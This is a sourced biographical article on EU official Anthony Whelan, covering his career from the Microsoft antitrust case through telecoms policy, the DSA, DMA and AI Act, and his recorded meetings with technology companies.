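# Anthony Whelan: European Commission official and digital adviser to Ursula von der Leyen

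## From the Irish bar to EU telecoms policy, 1990–2019

Anthony Whelan is an Irish barrister and career European Union official. Since 14 April 2026 he has been Director-General for Competition at the European Commission, where he is the most senior civil servant in the department that enforces EU competition law. Before that he spent almost six years as digital adviser to the Commission's President, Ursula von der Leyen, while the EU wrote its laws on online platforms and artificial intelligence.

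### Commissioners, cabinets and departments

The Commission is the EU's executive. It proposes laws, which the European Parliament and the Council (where national governments vote) amend and adopt, and it enforces some laws itself, especially competition law. The commissioners who lead it are politicians, one from each member state, each with a portfolio. Under them, civil servants called Directors-General run the permanent departments, the Directorates-General (DGs). Two DGs matter for Whelan's career. DG COMP handles antitrust, mergers and State aid, meaning public subsidies or tax advantages to companies, which the Commission must approve. DG CONNECT handles digital networks, content and technology. A separate Legal Service advises the whole Commission and represents it in court.

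Each commissioner also has a cabinet, a private office of political advisers led by a head of cabinet, in effect a chief of staff. A department official and an adviser can work on the same draft law, but the official's department collects the evidence and writes the text. The adviser, who has no department to command, tells the commissioner what to accept, passes the commissioner's wishes back to the officials and bargains with the other cabinets. Officials leave some public record of their work, such as a hearing or a name on a court file, but advisers leave much less, and the commissioner usually gets the credit or the blame. Whelan has moved back and forth between the two roles since 2006.

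### Dublin, Luxembourg, Brussels

Whelan studied law at Trinity College Dublin and took a master's degree at Cambridge in 1990. He then qualified as a barrister at the King's Inns in Dublin, also working as a researcher at Ireland's Law Reform Commission during his first year of training. From 1991 to 1995 he lectured in public law at Trinity. These dates and those of his later posts come from his official European Commission CV, *Anthony Whelan*.

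In 1995 he went to Luxembourg as legal secretary to Nial Fennelly, an Advocate General at the European Court of Justice. Advocates General write independent opinions on how the judges should decide a case, and their legal secretaries help with research and drafting. In a 2018 interview with Kevin Seery in *The Eagle*, a Trinity law student publication, Whelan said he had heard Fennelly was putting together a team and applied "a bit opportunistically".

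He joined the Commission's Legal Service in December 2000 and left in October 2006 for the cabinet of Neelie Kroes, then the competition commissioner. He became her head of cabinet in March 2008 and kept the job when she took over the digital portfolio in February 2010. A biography from the International Institute of Communications, *Anthony Whelan*, lists him as head of cabinet from 2006, but he was an ordinary member until March 2008. In *Whelan at the Wheel* (2026), the law firm Freshfields credits him with helping to manage the 2008 banking crisis, toughen action against cartels and develop the Digital Agenda for Europe, the Commission's programme for digital policy. This is plausible for a chief of staff, but the profile doesn't link him to any particular decision.

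In April 2013 he moved to DG CONNECT as a head of unit. From October he was also acting director for electronic communications networks and services, which he described to Seery as "a long and obscure title for what most people still call telecoms". He became permanent director on 1 August 2014, according to MLex's *Anthony Whelan appointed EU Commission director for electronic communications networks and services* (2014). Biographies that date his directorship from 2013 include his months as acting director. He remained in the post until November 2019.

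### The Microsoft case

The largest case of his years in the Legal Service began in December 1998 with a complaint from Sun Microsystems, an American server maker. Sun wanted the technical information that would let its servers work properly with Windows PCs, and Microsoft had not supplied it. After investigating for more than five years, the Commission decided on 24 March 2004 that Microsoft had twice abused a dominant position, and fined it €497,196,304.

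One abuse concerned servers for small office networks, which store shared files, run the printers and check who is logging in. According to the judgment of the Court of First Instance (2007), the Commission reasoned that because Microsoft had more than 90 per cent of the market for PC operating systems, a rival's server had to communicate with Windows to be of much use to an office. From October 1998 Microsoft refused to give competitors the specifications of its protocols, the rules by which Windows PCs and servers exchange messages. The other abuse was tying Windows Media Player to Windows, so that from May 1999 nobody could get Windows without it. The Commission ordered Microsoft to disclose the protocols and to offer a version of Windows without the player.

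Microsoft sued in June 2004, and thirteen judges heard the case from 24 to 28 April 2006. They had to decide, on the server question, when a dominant company must share something that intellectual property rights may protect. A press release from the Court of First Instance (2007) summarises the test. The refusal must concern something indispensable for business on a neighbouring market, be of a kind to exclude effective competition there, and keep a new product from consumers who might want it. Even then, the company may refuse if it has an objective justification. On complex economic and technical questions, the judges could look for manifest errors and check that the evidence was accurate, reliable and complete, but they could not replace the Commission's assessment with their own.

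Microsoft objected generally that the decision would make innovation unsafe. Its top lawyer, Brad Smith, said at the end of the hearing that companies had to be confident nobody would force them to hand valuable intellectual property to competitors (Taylor, 2006, in the newspaper *European Voice*).

Whelan argued the server part for the Commission. According to The Register's *Commission rejects MS server claims and demo* (2006), he told the judges that Microsoft had favoured interoperability while its own server product was in a minority position, and stopped providing the information once that changed. He accepted that Windows and rival systems could already work together to some extent. The question was how well, and he went through the workarounds that Microsoft had proposed:

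- Open standards did not let a rival's server act as a domain controller, the machine that manages users and their access to the network.
- Extra software on every PC would cost about as much as buying a Windows server.
- Reverse engineering was slow and uncertain. Samba, a free program that imitates a Windows server, had brought out a new version in 2003 to cope with Windows 2000, and it still could not do the domain controller's job.

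Whelan replied to the charge that rivals would clone Windows by saying that a specification describes how systems interact and that no one can derive the source code from it. He called the fear of cloning "a smokescreen of emotive jargon". He also denied that the growth of Linux, the open-source operating system, showed that competition was healthy: "It's a reshuffling of the fringe, but a fringe it remains."

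The Register's reporter called this a blistering performance. CDRinfo, a trade site, reported in *Microsoft EU Battle Gets Technical* (2006) that Whelan spoke for three and a half hours and sent many in the courtroom to sleep.

Whelan had a harder time the next day, when one of the judges, John D. Cooke, suggested to him that the information was "much more than trade secrets" and hugely valuable. According to Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft, EU Tussle over Software Code Access for Rivals* (2006), Whelan answered that the value Microsoft placed on it merely reflected the time and effort spent creating it. This was a weak answer, since the law often protects things precisely because they took time and effort to make. But the Commission's case did not depend on it, because the 2004 decision had assumed, in Microsoft's favour, that intellectual property rights might cover the protocols,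 and had applied the strict test anyway.

On 17 September 2007 the court upheld both findings of abuse and the whole fine. It agreed that rival servers had to work with Windows on an equal footing to be viable, and it rejected the cloning argument. It saw no need to decide whether the protocols enjoyed intellectual property protection. It ruled against the Commission on one point, holding that the Commission had no power to make Microsoft accept and pay for an independent monitoring trustee with access to its premises, staff and source code.

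According to Freshfields' profile, Whelan led the defence. The judgment lists him throughout as one of the Commission's agents, of whom there were four and later three, but doesn't identify a leader. He certainly presented a large share of the Commission's case at the hearing, including on the last day, when the court turned to the legal background and the fine (Agence Europe, *Legal background and call for fine to be rejected or reduced*, 2006). Some of his best points were not new. The distinction between specifications and source code, for instance, was already in the 2004 decision. Because he was speaking for a client, his speeches are poor evidence of his own views on software markets.

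Profiles are also imprecise about the dates. The Irish Times' *The Co Clare man taking over as von der Leyen's acting chief* dates the fine to 2006, the year of the hearing. When the judgment came, Whelan had been out of the Legal Service for almost a year and was working for Kroes, the commissioner who welcomed the result.

### Access to networks, net neutrality and roaming

Nearly nine years passed between Sun's complaint and the judgment. Telecoms law deals with a similar problem, a company that owns something its rivals need, but sets the terms of access in advance. A national regulator defines a market, assesses whether any operator has significant market power in it, and drafts obligations for that operator. The regulator must consult nationally and at EU level before adopting them, as Vangelista (2025) explains in teaching slides on the current rules.

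Whelan's directorate supervised those drafts. He gave Seery the example of Eir, whose network is dominant across Ireland. The rules give competitors such as Vodafone and Sky access to that network. He pointed out that broadband is physical, and "just because you have it in Dublin doesn't mean you have it in Clonakilty". Common rules could not change that, but they could let companies compete to build and use networks on broadly similar terms in every country.

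The best-known law of Whelan's telecoms years began with Kroes, who in May 2013 urged members of the European Parliament to end mobile roaming costs and guarantee net neutrality before the next European elections (The Next Web, 2013). The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2013) followed on 11 September. Whelan had run Kroes's cabinet until March of that year and by September was a head of unit in the department responsible. Parliament and governments reached a deal on 30 June 2015, when he was a director, and it became the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2015/2120* (2015) that November.

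Net neutrality means that internet providers treat traffic evenly. According to a summary by the economics consultancy Oxera (2016), the regulation forbids providers from blocking particular services and lets them slow down or favour traffic only for technical reasons. Whelan gave Seery the example of phone calls, saying that a mobile operator should not protect its own revenue by blocking competing online voice services.

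Michel Reimon, the Green group's telecoms spokesperson, doubted that the text would achieve this. In Greens/EFA's *EU e-comms rules* (2015), he called the package a sham because it allowed "traffic management" and "specialised services", which operators may run separately from ordinary internet access. Much then depended on the guidelines that BEREC, the body of European telecoms regulators, issued in August 2016. According to Fortune (2016), campaigners who had feared the loopholes declared a resounding victory, provided national regulators enforced the rules properly.

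Roaming was more awkward for the Commission. From June 2017 travellers would pay the same abroad as at home, but a customer could then buy a SIM card in a cheap country and use it permanently in an expensive one. The law therefore allowed a "fair use" limit and required the Commission to define it. The Commission withdrew its first draft, which contained a 90-day threshold, on the instruction of its President, Jean-Claude Juncker, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. The replacement had no limit on days or volume. Instead, operators could check whether a customer lived in the country of the SIM card or had stable links with it, according to EUbusiness' *New EU roaming plan drops time limits*.

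On 26 September 2016 Whelan and his Director-General, Roberto Viola, took the new version to the Parliament's industry committee, where members received it well, according to Agence Europe's *Roaming*. In October the operators' trade associations, ETNO and GSMA (2016), complained that the draft was inconsistent with the regulation and warned of legal challenges.

The EU also had to settle who would pay for roaming. When a customer roams, the home operator buys capacity from a foreign network, and if that costs more than the customer pays at home, the operator loses money on every gigabyte. In January 2017 Parliament and governments agreed to cap these wholesale prices. The cap for data started at €7.70 per gigabyte in June 2017 and fell in steps to €2.50 in 2022, according to the Italian site DIMT. Surcharges for ordinary travel ended on 15 June 2017.

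Irish Legal News' *Irish lawyer to lead EU's competition law directorate* credits Whelan with leading the negotiations on abolishing roaming charges. A speaker biography, Global Competition Review's *Anthony Whelan*, has almost the same sentence, so both probably draw on one official text and count as a single source. The claim fits his post, and he told Seery that he sat in on legislative discussions in the Council and Parliament. But Kroes had launched the proposal, and what he called the "ten-year campaign" against roaming charges was well under way before he came to telecoms. The biographies also omit the withdrawn draft, which presumably came from his own department.

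His directorate's other large project was the European Electronic Communications Code, which the Commission proposed in September 2016 to overhaul the four directives then governing telecoms (Ó Fathaigh, *European Commission*, 2016). It was meant to encourage investment in fast networks, partly by making the rules for shared investment more predictable, while keeping competition and consumer protection. Whelan spoke for the Commission at a Parliament hearing on the proposal. The Code became law in December 2018, and in January 2019 he spoke at a seminar on how to apply it (CERRE, *New European Electronic Communications Code*, 2019). In January 2026 the Commission proposed revising the rules again through a Digital Networks Act, which would give operators radio spectrum for an unlimited time but would not make large technology companies help pay for broadband (Reuters, *European telcos to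 get unlimited radio spectrum under EU draft law*, 2026).

Whelan gave Seery a separate reason for common European rules for online services. He said the online economy is "so immaterial" that a company can offer a service in some or all member states almost at once, and that it can expand legally far more easily if it has to comply with only one set of rules. He added that such rules should also reflect the social concerns of European citizens. Whelan was a serving director explaining his department's policy to law students, and he said nothing in the interview that departed from the Commission's line. Online services became his main subject in von der Leyen's cabinet from December 2019.

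## Advising the President on the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act

Whelan joined von der Leyen's cabinet in December 2019, the month her Commission took office. His title was digital adviser, but he also advised her on single market, industrial and competition policy, according to Global Competition Review. The Irish Times reported that part of the job was to liaise with Margrethe Vestager. Vestager was competition commissioner and an Executive Vice-President, one of the senior commissioners who coordinate the others.

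This link mattered because no single commissioner was in charge of digital policy. Kroes had held a digital portfolio of her own, but von der Leyen divided the subject between two people, as Telecompaper's *EU competition chief Vestager gets bigger role on digital issues* (2019) explained. Vestager had DG COMP and coordinated all the commissioners on digital matters, while the internal market commissioner had DG CONNECT, according to the Centre for European Policy's *Von der Leyen's tasks for the new EU Commission* (2019). Thierry Breton, a former French finance minister, became internal market commissioner.

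Vestager therefore had to coordinate a law whose drafters worked for Breton. In her mission letter to Vestager, quoted in VoxEU, von der Leyen asked her to coordinate the work on "upgrading our liability and safety rules for digital platforms". The President's cabinet was the obvious place to settle disagreements between the two commissioners.

### How a draft reaches the commissioners

A Commission proposal usually begins in a department. Officials publish an outline of the problem and the options, consult the public and assess the likely effects. They then send a draft to the Legal Service and other interested departments. If officials can't agree on something, advisers from the commissioners' cabinets work through it in meetings chaired by a member of the President's cabinet. The heads of cabinet then prepare the weekly meeting of the commissioners, who adopt the proposal together.

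The President's adviser can influence a proposal at several stages. Before drafting begins, he can tell the department responsible which option the President prefers. When he chairs meetings with the other cabinets, he can press them towards a particular compromise. The President also controls the agenda of the Commission's weekly meeting, so her staff can hold back a draft she dislikes. Once Parliament and the Council start amending the proposal, the adviser can help decide which changes the Commission will accept.

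These powers come with the job under any President, but they probably mattered more under von der Leyen. The Irish Times (2026) reported that she had centralised much of the decision-making in her team of advisers.

### The Digital Services Act

The DSA sets out what online services must do about illegal content and other risks. It builds on a directive from 2000, under which a company that stores users' posts is generally not liable for an illegal post until it knows about it. The DSA keeps that principle and adds duties that depend on the service's type and size. According to Wikipedia's *Digital Services Act*, all intermediary services have basic obligations, and online platforms such as social networks and marketplaces have more. Platforms and search engines with over 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population, have the most.

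X, formerly Twitter, must have a system for users to report posts they consider illegal, and must decide what to do about each report. If it removes a post, it must give the author reasons and a way to complain. Much smaller social networks have these duties too. Because X is above the size threshold, it must also assess every year how its design and recommendation system might spread illegal content or harm public debate, reduce those risks, and pay for an independent audit. The Commission supervises these extra duties itself and can fine a company up to 6 per cent of its worldwide turnover.

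In August 2024 Euronews reported that X was losing users in the EU but was still well above the threshold for the heaviest duties, while the messaging service Telegram remained below it. This left Belgian authorities to monitor a rise in drug channels on Telegram.

### The Digital Markets Act

The DMA deals with the market power of the largest platforms. In an ordinary antitrust case, the Commission has to define a market, show that a company dominates it and prove that the company abused that position, which can take years, as it did with Microsoft. According to Bird & Bird's *Largest online platforms prepare for sweeping digital regulation after landmark agreement*, Vestager was among those who feared that digital markets could "tip" towards one company before the authorities could remedy a breach.

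Under the DMA the rules come first. The Commission designates as a gatekeeper a company that runs an important gateway between businesses and their customers, such as an app store, a search engine or an operating system. It presumes that a company qualifies if it meets three conditions:

- It has annual EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion, or a market value of at least €75 billion, and offers the same service in at least three member states.
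- The service has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU.
- The service has reached those user numbers in each of the last three years.

A company can contest the presumption. If it fails, it has six months to comply with a list of obligations and bans, including a ban on ranking its own services above those of rivals. The Commission doesn't have to prove that a particular practice harmed competition. The rules apply "before any specific anti-competitive behaviour has been identified or reported", according to EsadeGeo's *Implementing the Digital Markets Act* (2026).

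The DMA requires Apple to let other companies' products work with iOS, the iPhone's operating system. In 2025, the European Commission issued two decisions on how Apple should do this. One set conditions for connected devices such as smartwatches, and the other covered how outside companies can request access. Because Apple's duty was already law, the Commission only had to specify what it required, whereas in the Microsoft case Whelan and his colleagues had to convince a court that rivals could not compete effectively without Microsoft's protocols.

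The DMA draws heavily on earlier antitrust cases against the big American technology companies, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. ITIF, an American think tank, objected in *Digital Markets Act* (2021) that the act puts precaution ahead of innovation. EsadeGeo sees a risk of overreach because nobody has given a working definition of the act's two aims, contestability and fairness. That problem is smaller for a specific ban than for a broad duty such as Apple's, where the Commission has to decide how much access is enough.

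### From proposal to application

Vestager and Breton presented both proposals on 15 December 2020, at a press conference pictured in Human Rights Watch's *EU Digital Regulation*. According to Crowell & Moring's *Digital Markets Act* (2022), Parliament and the Council agreed on the DMA on 24 March 2022. They agreed on the DSA the following month.

The DMA entered into force on 1 November 2022 and applied from 2 May 2023, and gatekeepers had to comply by March 2024, according to Hausfeld's *The EU Digital Markets Act*. The DSA entered into force on 16 November 2022. The largest platforms had to comply from late August 2023, and the whole law applied from 17 February 2024.

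### Whelan's part in the two laws

The Commission gave Whelan credit for the DSA when it promoted him in April 2026. Irish Legal News printed a passage praising his ability to steer sensitive files, "delivering legislation such as the Digital Services Act (DSA)". The Law Society of Ireland's *Irishman to head EU's competition department* (2026) attributes the praise to the Commission, which was in a position to know what he had done but was also explaining why it had chosen him for a prized job. "Delivering" could mean that he shaped the law's contents, or that he kept the departments and cabinets working until they had a text. The Commission's statement also mentions "managing the political steering of the different legislative files", which sounds more like the second.

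The claims about Whelan's role in the DMA come from outside the Commission. Freshfields wrote on 14 April 2026 that he had led "the early policy drive" on it. A week later Marco Colino (2026), in *Von der Leyen's latest move*, called him one of the law's "fundamental drivers". Both have reason to follow such matters closely, since Marco Colino is a competition law scholar in Hong Kong and Freshfields advises companies that deal with DG COMP. But each makes the claim in a single line of a profile and gives no document, witness or example, so both may be repeating what is commonly said about him in Brussels.

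Neither law began with Whelan. Von der Leyen had promised a Digital Services Act in her 2019 bid for the presidency, before he joined her staff. According to ITIF, the Commission also tried in 2019, during negotiations on an earlier regulation about platforms and their business customers, to ban some of the practices that the DMA later covered. Many member states blocked the attempt.

But the form of the DMA was still undecided when Whelan arrived. In February 2020 the Commission announced economic rules for platforms as part of a wider Digital Services Act package. CERRE's *Digital Markets Act* (2020) lists the options that officials were considering that June: revising the existing regulation on platforms and businesses, giving regulators powers to collect information from gatekeepers, or creating a new set of advance rules. DLA Piper's *Setting new precedents* (2020) describes two linked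 consultations that the Commission held over the summer, one on the DSA package and the other from DG COMP, which wanted a new power to investigate and correct whole markets. By December these ideas had become a separate law with a list of obligations for gatekeepers. If Whelan did lead an early drive, it was probably during these months.

Other people's roles in the two acts are better documented than Whelan's. Filomena Chirico was an expert in Breton's cabinet until the end of 2022, and her Informa Connect biography gives her "responsibility for the preparation and negotiations" of both acts. This is only a conference profile, but it is more specific than anything comparable about Whelan. Vestager and Breton had to defend the proposals in public and took much of the pressure. *Platform lobbying* (Gorwa, Lechowski and Schneiß, 2024) describes a leaked Google strategy for the DSA that the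 French weekly *Le Point* published in October 2020. The strategy included ways to put pressure on Breton and to create conflict between Commission departments.

According to Gorwa and colleagues, Spotify's policy staff also contacted the President's cabinet in November 2020, a month before the proposals came out, to present a new coalition of businesses that depend on app stores. Lobbyists evidently thought the cabinet worth approaching, but the contact doesn't show what Whelan or anyone else there did with the text.

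After December 2020 much of the work moved to Parliament and the Council. Each law had a rapporteur, the member who leads Parliament's work on a bill. Christel Schaldemose, a Danish Social Democrat, was rapporteur for the DSA, and CSIS's *EU's Perspective on Digital Regulations with the Lead Negotiator* (2025) describes her as lead negotiator. BEREC's *Speaker Bios* (2021) lists Andreas Schwab, a German Christian Democrat, as rapporteur for the DMA. Parliament's internal market committee spent more than a year on the DSA, with opinions from seven other committees, while national governments worked out their own position.

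The laws changed substantially before they were adopted. Parliament pressed successfully for two measures that the Commission had not proposed. The DSA bans advertising that targets children using their personal data, and the DMA requires the largest messaging services to work with smaller ones.

Gorwa and colleagues studied companies' influence on the DSA and warned that researchers would struggle to show that a particular meeting or intervention changed the text, even if they knew what everyone wanted at each stage. The consultation drew 2,863 responses, and the final bargaining took place in private. The same warning applies to the influence of officials.

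Whelan appeared at conferences in these years, and the European Internet Forum's *Speaker profile* introduces him as von der Leyen's digital policy adviser, but no remark by him on either law from 2020 to 2025 seems to have reached the press. His earlier statements in the Microsoft case and to Seery fit both laws reasonably well, but he was presenting the Commission's position then, so it would be a mistake to treat the two laws as his personal programme.

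On this evidence, the Commission's claim is credible if it means that he helped get the DSA through the institution. That was his job, and he held it from before the proposal until after the law applied in full. The claim that he led the early work on the DMA is plausible, given his post and background in competition and telecoms law, but unproven.

### Acting head of cabinet and economic adviser

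In spring 2024 von der Leyen's head of cabinet, Björn Seibert, took leave to run her campaign for a second term, and Whelan replaced him until early June. The Irish Times described Seibert as a powerful figure in Brussels and took Whelan's selection as a sign of the President's trust. An EU official who had worked with Whelan told the newspaper that he was "very effective in a non-flashy way".

He took over at a quiet time for legislation, two months before the European elections. The Irish Times thought the Commission unlikely to propose much before the vote. The cabinet still had plenty to do behind the scenes, including preparing for a possible Donald Trump victory in that November's American election. Whelan's temporary post is therefore better evidence of his standing with von der Leyen than of influence over any particular law.

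After von der Leyen won her second term in July 2024, Whelan served for some months as her top adviser on economic affairs, according to The Irish Times' *Irishman Anthony Whelan appointed to senior job in European Commission*. But Global Competition Review calls him "senior economic adviser", and a biography from the legal publisher Lexxion calls him "acting Economic Adviser". The European Commission's *Anthony Whelan appointed as Director-General of DG Competition* (2026) describes him as the President's former adviser for "competition, digital policy and economic affairs".

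His official European Commission CV has a single entry for December 2019 to September 2025, as digital adviser and member of cabinet. It omits the economic post and his time as acting head of cabinet, most likely because he took on both roles temporarily while keeping his formal post.

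## Artificial intelligence policy and his meetings with technology companies

As digital adviser, Whelan also covered AI, the subject of the third big digital law of von der Leyen's first term. Before he worked for her, she had promised in her political guidelines, published in July 2019 when she was a candidate for the presidency, to propose legislation on the "human and ethical implications" of AI within 100 days of taking office.

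### From the promise to the AI Act

On 19 February 2020, 80 days into its term, the Commission published a white paper on AI, which set out options for consultation, but it had not yet proposed legislation. The white paper suggested binding requirements only for high-risk uses of AI, and judged risk by both the sector and the use. Healthcare is a sensitive sector, for example, but a fault in a hospital's appointment system would not normally endanger anyone, so the strict rules would not cover it.

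The proposal for the AI Act followed in April 2021. Vestager and Breton presented it, according to PYMNTS, a business news site. Officials in DG CONNECT had written it, including Gabriele Mazzini, who is usually named as its lead author.

The AI Act regulates most systems according to what people use them for:

- It bans a few practices, such as social scoring and the use of AI to infer the emotions of employees or pupils, except for medical or safety reasons.
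- It allows high-risk uses under conditions. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants must manage the risks, check the quality of its data, keep records and let a person oversee the system. Similar duties cover AI in the safety components of products such as lifts.
- It requires openness in some other cases. A chatbot's maker must ensure that users know they are dealing with a machine, and people who publish deepfakes must generally disclose them.
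- It adds almost no duties for everything else, such as spam filters.

The highest fine, for a banned practice, is €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is more.

### The dispute over general-purpose models

This scheme didn't fit general-purpose models such as the one behind ChatGPT, which can write a poem or screen job applicants. The 2021 proposal had no specific rules for such models. In late 2022, just after ChatGPT came out, national governments in the Council proposed applying some of the high-risk requirements to them, but left the hard questions for the Commission to settle later. Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, attributes this in *Byte by byte* (2023) to intense lobbying by big technology companies, which wanted the duties to fall on "downstream deployers", the businesses that put a model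 to a particular use.

It was debatable whether a model's developer or its deployer should be responsible. A deployer knows what it is using the model for, which the developer often doesn't. But only the developer knows how it trained the model, and a small company that rents access to a model can't test it thoroughly or repair it. In June 2023 Parliament voted to put duties on the developers.

That November, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for the models themselves and proposed codes of conduct instead. France and Germany had their own developers to protect, Mistral and Aleph Alpha. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech's last-minute blitz is further diluting the AI Act* complained that major member states, under pressure from both Big Tech and their own industry, wanted to leave the most advanced models unregulated.

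Parliament and the Council settled the matter on 8 December 2023 with two levels of binding duties. Every provider of a general-purpose model must:

- keep technical documentation for the authorities;
- give the businesses that build on the model the information they need;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the training data.

Open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless they pose a "systemic risk", meaning they could do serious harm across society. The act presumes such a risk if the developer used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (elementary calculations) to train the model, although the developer can contest this. Developers of models with systemic risk must also test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The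 act's preamble lists possible risks, including loss of human control and help with chemical or biological weapons.

The act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and the duties for general-purpose models applied a year later. Because a duty to "assess and mitigate" risks can mean many things, the Commission had independent experts write a code of practice with more detailed commitments. The code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign it must find another way to show that they comply with the act. The Commission published the final version on 10 July 2025. Most of the leading developers signed, but Meta refused, and Elon Musk's xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security.

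Whelan left the cabinet that September. On 7 May 2026 the EU institutions provisionally agreed on the first amendments to the act, which postpone the rules for high-risk AI systems by 16 months and extend simplified compliance to companies with up to 750 employees, according to The Next Web's *Europe's biggest tech CEOs have formed a standing lobby group*.

### Von der Leyen on extreme risk

In her State of the Union speech on 13 September 2023, von der Leyen repeated a warning that hundreds of AI researchers and executives had signed that May, which said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. She added that the technology was moving faster than even its developers had anticipated, and that there was a "narrowing window of opportunity" to guide it responsibly. She proposed an international panel on AI, modelled on the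 one that assesses climate science, and offered European start-ups time on the EU's supercomputers.

Von der Leyen was more practical on 2 November, at the AI safety summit that the British government held at Bletchley Park. She called for independent scientists with the resources to evaluate the risks, safety standards accepted worldwide, a standard practice of reporting and following up serious incidents, and an international system of alerts. The AI Act includes a version of her proposal on serious incidents.

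These speeches show that von der Leyen took the warnings seriously enough to base policy proposals on them, but she gave no estimate of her own of how likely a catastrophe was. By 2025 she was talking more about investment and competitiveness, though she still expected rapid progress. In a speech on the EU budget that May, she said that AI might approach human reasoning the following year, whereas people had expected this around 2050 when the budget was negotiated.

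There is no evidence that Whelan wrote or suggested the AI passages in these speeches, although a digital adviser would normally see such passages before the President delivered them. The passages do not indicate his own opinions.

### Whelan's own record on AI

Whelan has no known public position on AI safety or catastrophic risk. Neither the 2024 Irish Times profile nor the European Internet Forum's biography of him quotes him on AI or credits him with any part of the AI Act. He may well have discussed AI at conferences, where many remarks go unreported, and the minutes of his meetings may record some of his views. The lack of quotations is therefore weak evidence of what he thought or told the President.

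His link to the code of practice is weaker than his link to the act. The experts drafted the code between autumn 2024 and summer 2025. He was von der Leyen's economic adviser for some of the time after her re-election in July 2024, and he may not have handled AI day to day.

### The register of his meetings

The best evidence of his work on AI is the Commission's list of meetings with lobbyists, which gives the date, place, subject and attending officials for each meeting. The Irish Times reviewed the list in 2024 and described Whelan as the President's "point person" for large technology companies, including Google, Amazon and the payments company Stripe. He had also met executives from telecoms companies such as Huawei, Vodafone and Nokia.

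LobbyFacts, a website run by Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl, sorts the Commission's data by company. Its page *Meta Platforms Ireland Limited and its various subsidiaries* lists five meetings between Whelan and Meta up to May 2024. The first, on 3 December 2019, took place two days after the new Commission took office and covered advertising, data, AI, illegal content and disinformation. Later meetings covered transatlantic data transfers (2020), "digital issues" (2021) and the metaverse (2022). The last, on 30 November 2023, is described only as "on AI".

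LobbyFacts' *Microsoft Corporation* lists six meetings between Whelan and the company up to early 2025. The first, on 20 December 2019, was about AI, data and online privacy. Whelan had argued against Microsoft in court more than thirteen years earlier. The other five meetings covered the Green Deal and digital issues, child sexual abuse material and the DSA, digital sovereignty and the recovery plan, competition rules, and an introduction to Microsoft's new head of European affairs. The meeting on digital sovereignty took place on 12 April 2021, nine days before the Commission proposed the AI Act, but its listed subject doesn't include AI.

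Public requests for EU documents on the website AsktheEU reveal more meetings. Amazon met Whelan on 12 April 2022, according to AsktheEU's *Access to documents request*. Kayali asked about two more Amazon meetings that year, on 20 October and 9 December, in *Ursula von der Leyen cabinet meetings with Amazon*. Teffer (2024) asked about a fourth, on 8 March 2024, in *Amazon meeting cabinet VDL*. There were also two meetings with Google and one with the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. Fanta requested papers about the Atlantic Council meeting in *Meeting of Anthony Whelan with Atlantic Council on 13-09-2024*.

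| Organisation | Meetings identified | Subject includes AI |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6 | 1 |
| Meta | 5 | 2 |
| Amazon | 4 | Not established |
| Google | 2 | Not established |
| Atlantic Council | 1 | Not established |

This makes 18 meetings, at least three of which covered AI. More may have, because a phrase like "digital issues" could include AI. The full total is higher, since this count leaves out Stripe and the telecoms companies.

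The 18 include no AI laboratory such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Mistral, and no civil society group unless one counts the Atlantic Council. This is weak evidence that he didn't meet them, because LobbyFacts' pages for Meta and Microsoft list only those companies' meetings, and people who file document requests are often looking for Big Tech. Other parts of the Commission met a wider range of people. A request on AsktheEU lists meetings that Vestager or her cabinet held in April 2024 with Mistral and with Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour.

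Vestager's cabinet also seems to have dealt with the AI Act more often. Her adviser Werner Stengg attended six meetings with Meta or Microsoft whose subjects included AI or language models, twice as many as Whelan. Stengg met Microsoft about the white paper in September 2020 and about the AI Act in March 2023. He also discussed the act with Meta on 1 December 2023, the day after Whelan's meeting "on AI". Her cabinet may have handled the details while the President's adviser joined on larger or more political questions, but the meetings are too few to be sure.

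### Two requests about Google

EU citizens and residents have a right to access documents held by EU institutions (European Ombudsman, 2025). Felix Duffy of LobbyControl used this right to request records of both of Whelan's known meetings with Google. For each meeting, he asked for everything related to it, including emails, handwritten notes, briefings and recordings.

The first meeting, between Whelan and Google, took place on 10 February 2021, eight weeks after the Commission proposed the DSA and DMA and ten weeks before it proposed the AI Act. Duffy filed his request, *2021-02-10 Google Meeting*, on 3 July 2024, and the Commission released two redacted documents. One is a report of a video call with Karan Bhatia, whom Google's *Karan Bhatia* identifies as the company's head of government affairs and public policy. The other is later correspondence titled "Google Thanks and follow up".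 Neither title mentions a subject, but given the date, platform regulation is at least as likely as AI.

The second meeting was on 27 June 2023, two weeks after Parliament voted for duties on the developers of AI models. Duffy requested documents about it on 19 December 2024, under the title *2023-06-27 Cabinet member of Ursula von der Leyen meeting with Google*, and this time the Commission had none. This differs from a refusal, in which an institution gives a legal reason for withholding a document it has. Perhaps nobody took minutes, or somebody did and never filed them. Emails about the meeting may also have been deleted, because the Commission automatically deletes unregistered emails after some months and Duffy asked almost eighteen months after the meeting.

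The cabinet's record-keeping was uneven. The Commission found minutes of the March 2024 Amazon meeting when Teffer asked for them two weeks after it. In reply to Verheecke, in *Meeting between Anthony Whelan and Amazon Europe Core SARL*, it also found a report of the December 2022 meeting. The report's title refers to a "New Internal Market Report". But for a conversation with Google in the middle of the AI Act negotiations, the public has only a date and two names. The Commission's policy is now stricter. According to its *Transparency* page, the President, commissioners and their cabinets now publish minutes of all their meetings with interest representatives.

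### Access and influence

Beyond the missing minutes, campaigners argue that technology companies get so much more access than anyone else that officials come to see the problem as the companies do. Corporate Europe Observatory's *The lobbying ghost in the machine* (2023) says the companies lobbied the Commission while it was first drafting the AI Act to let developers assess their own high-risk systems, and gained influence through an expert group dominated by industry. It also counts at least 565 meetings on the act between members of the European Parliament and business interests.

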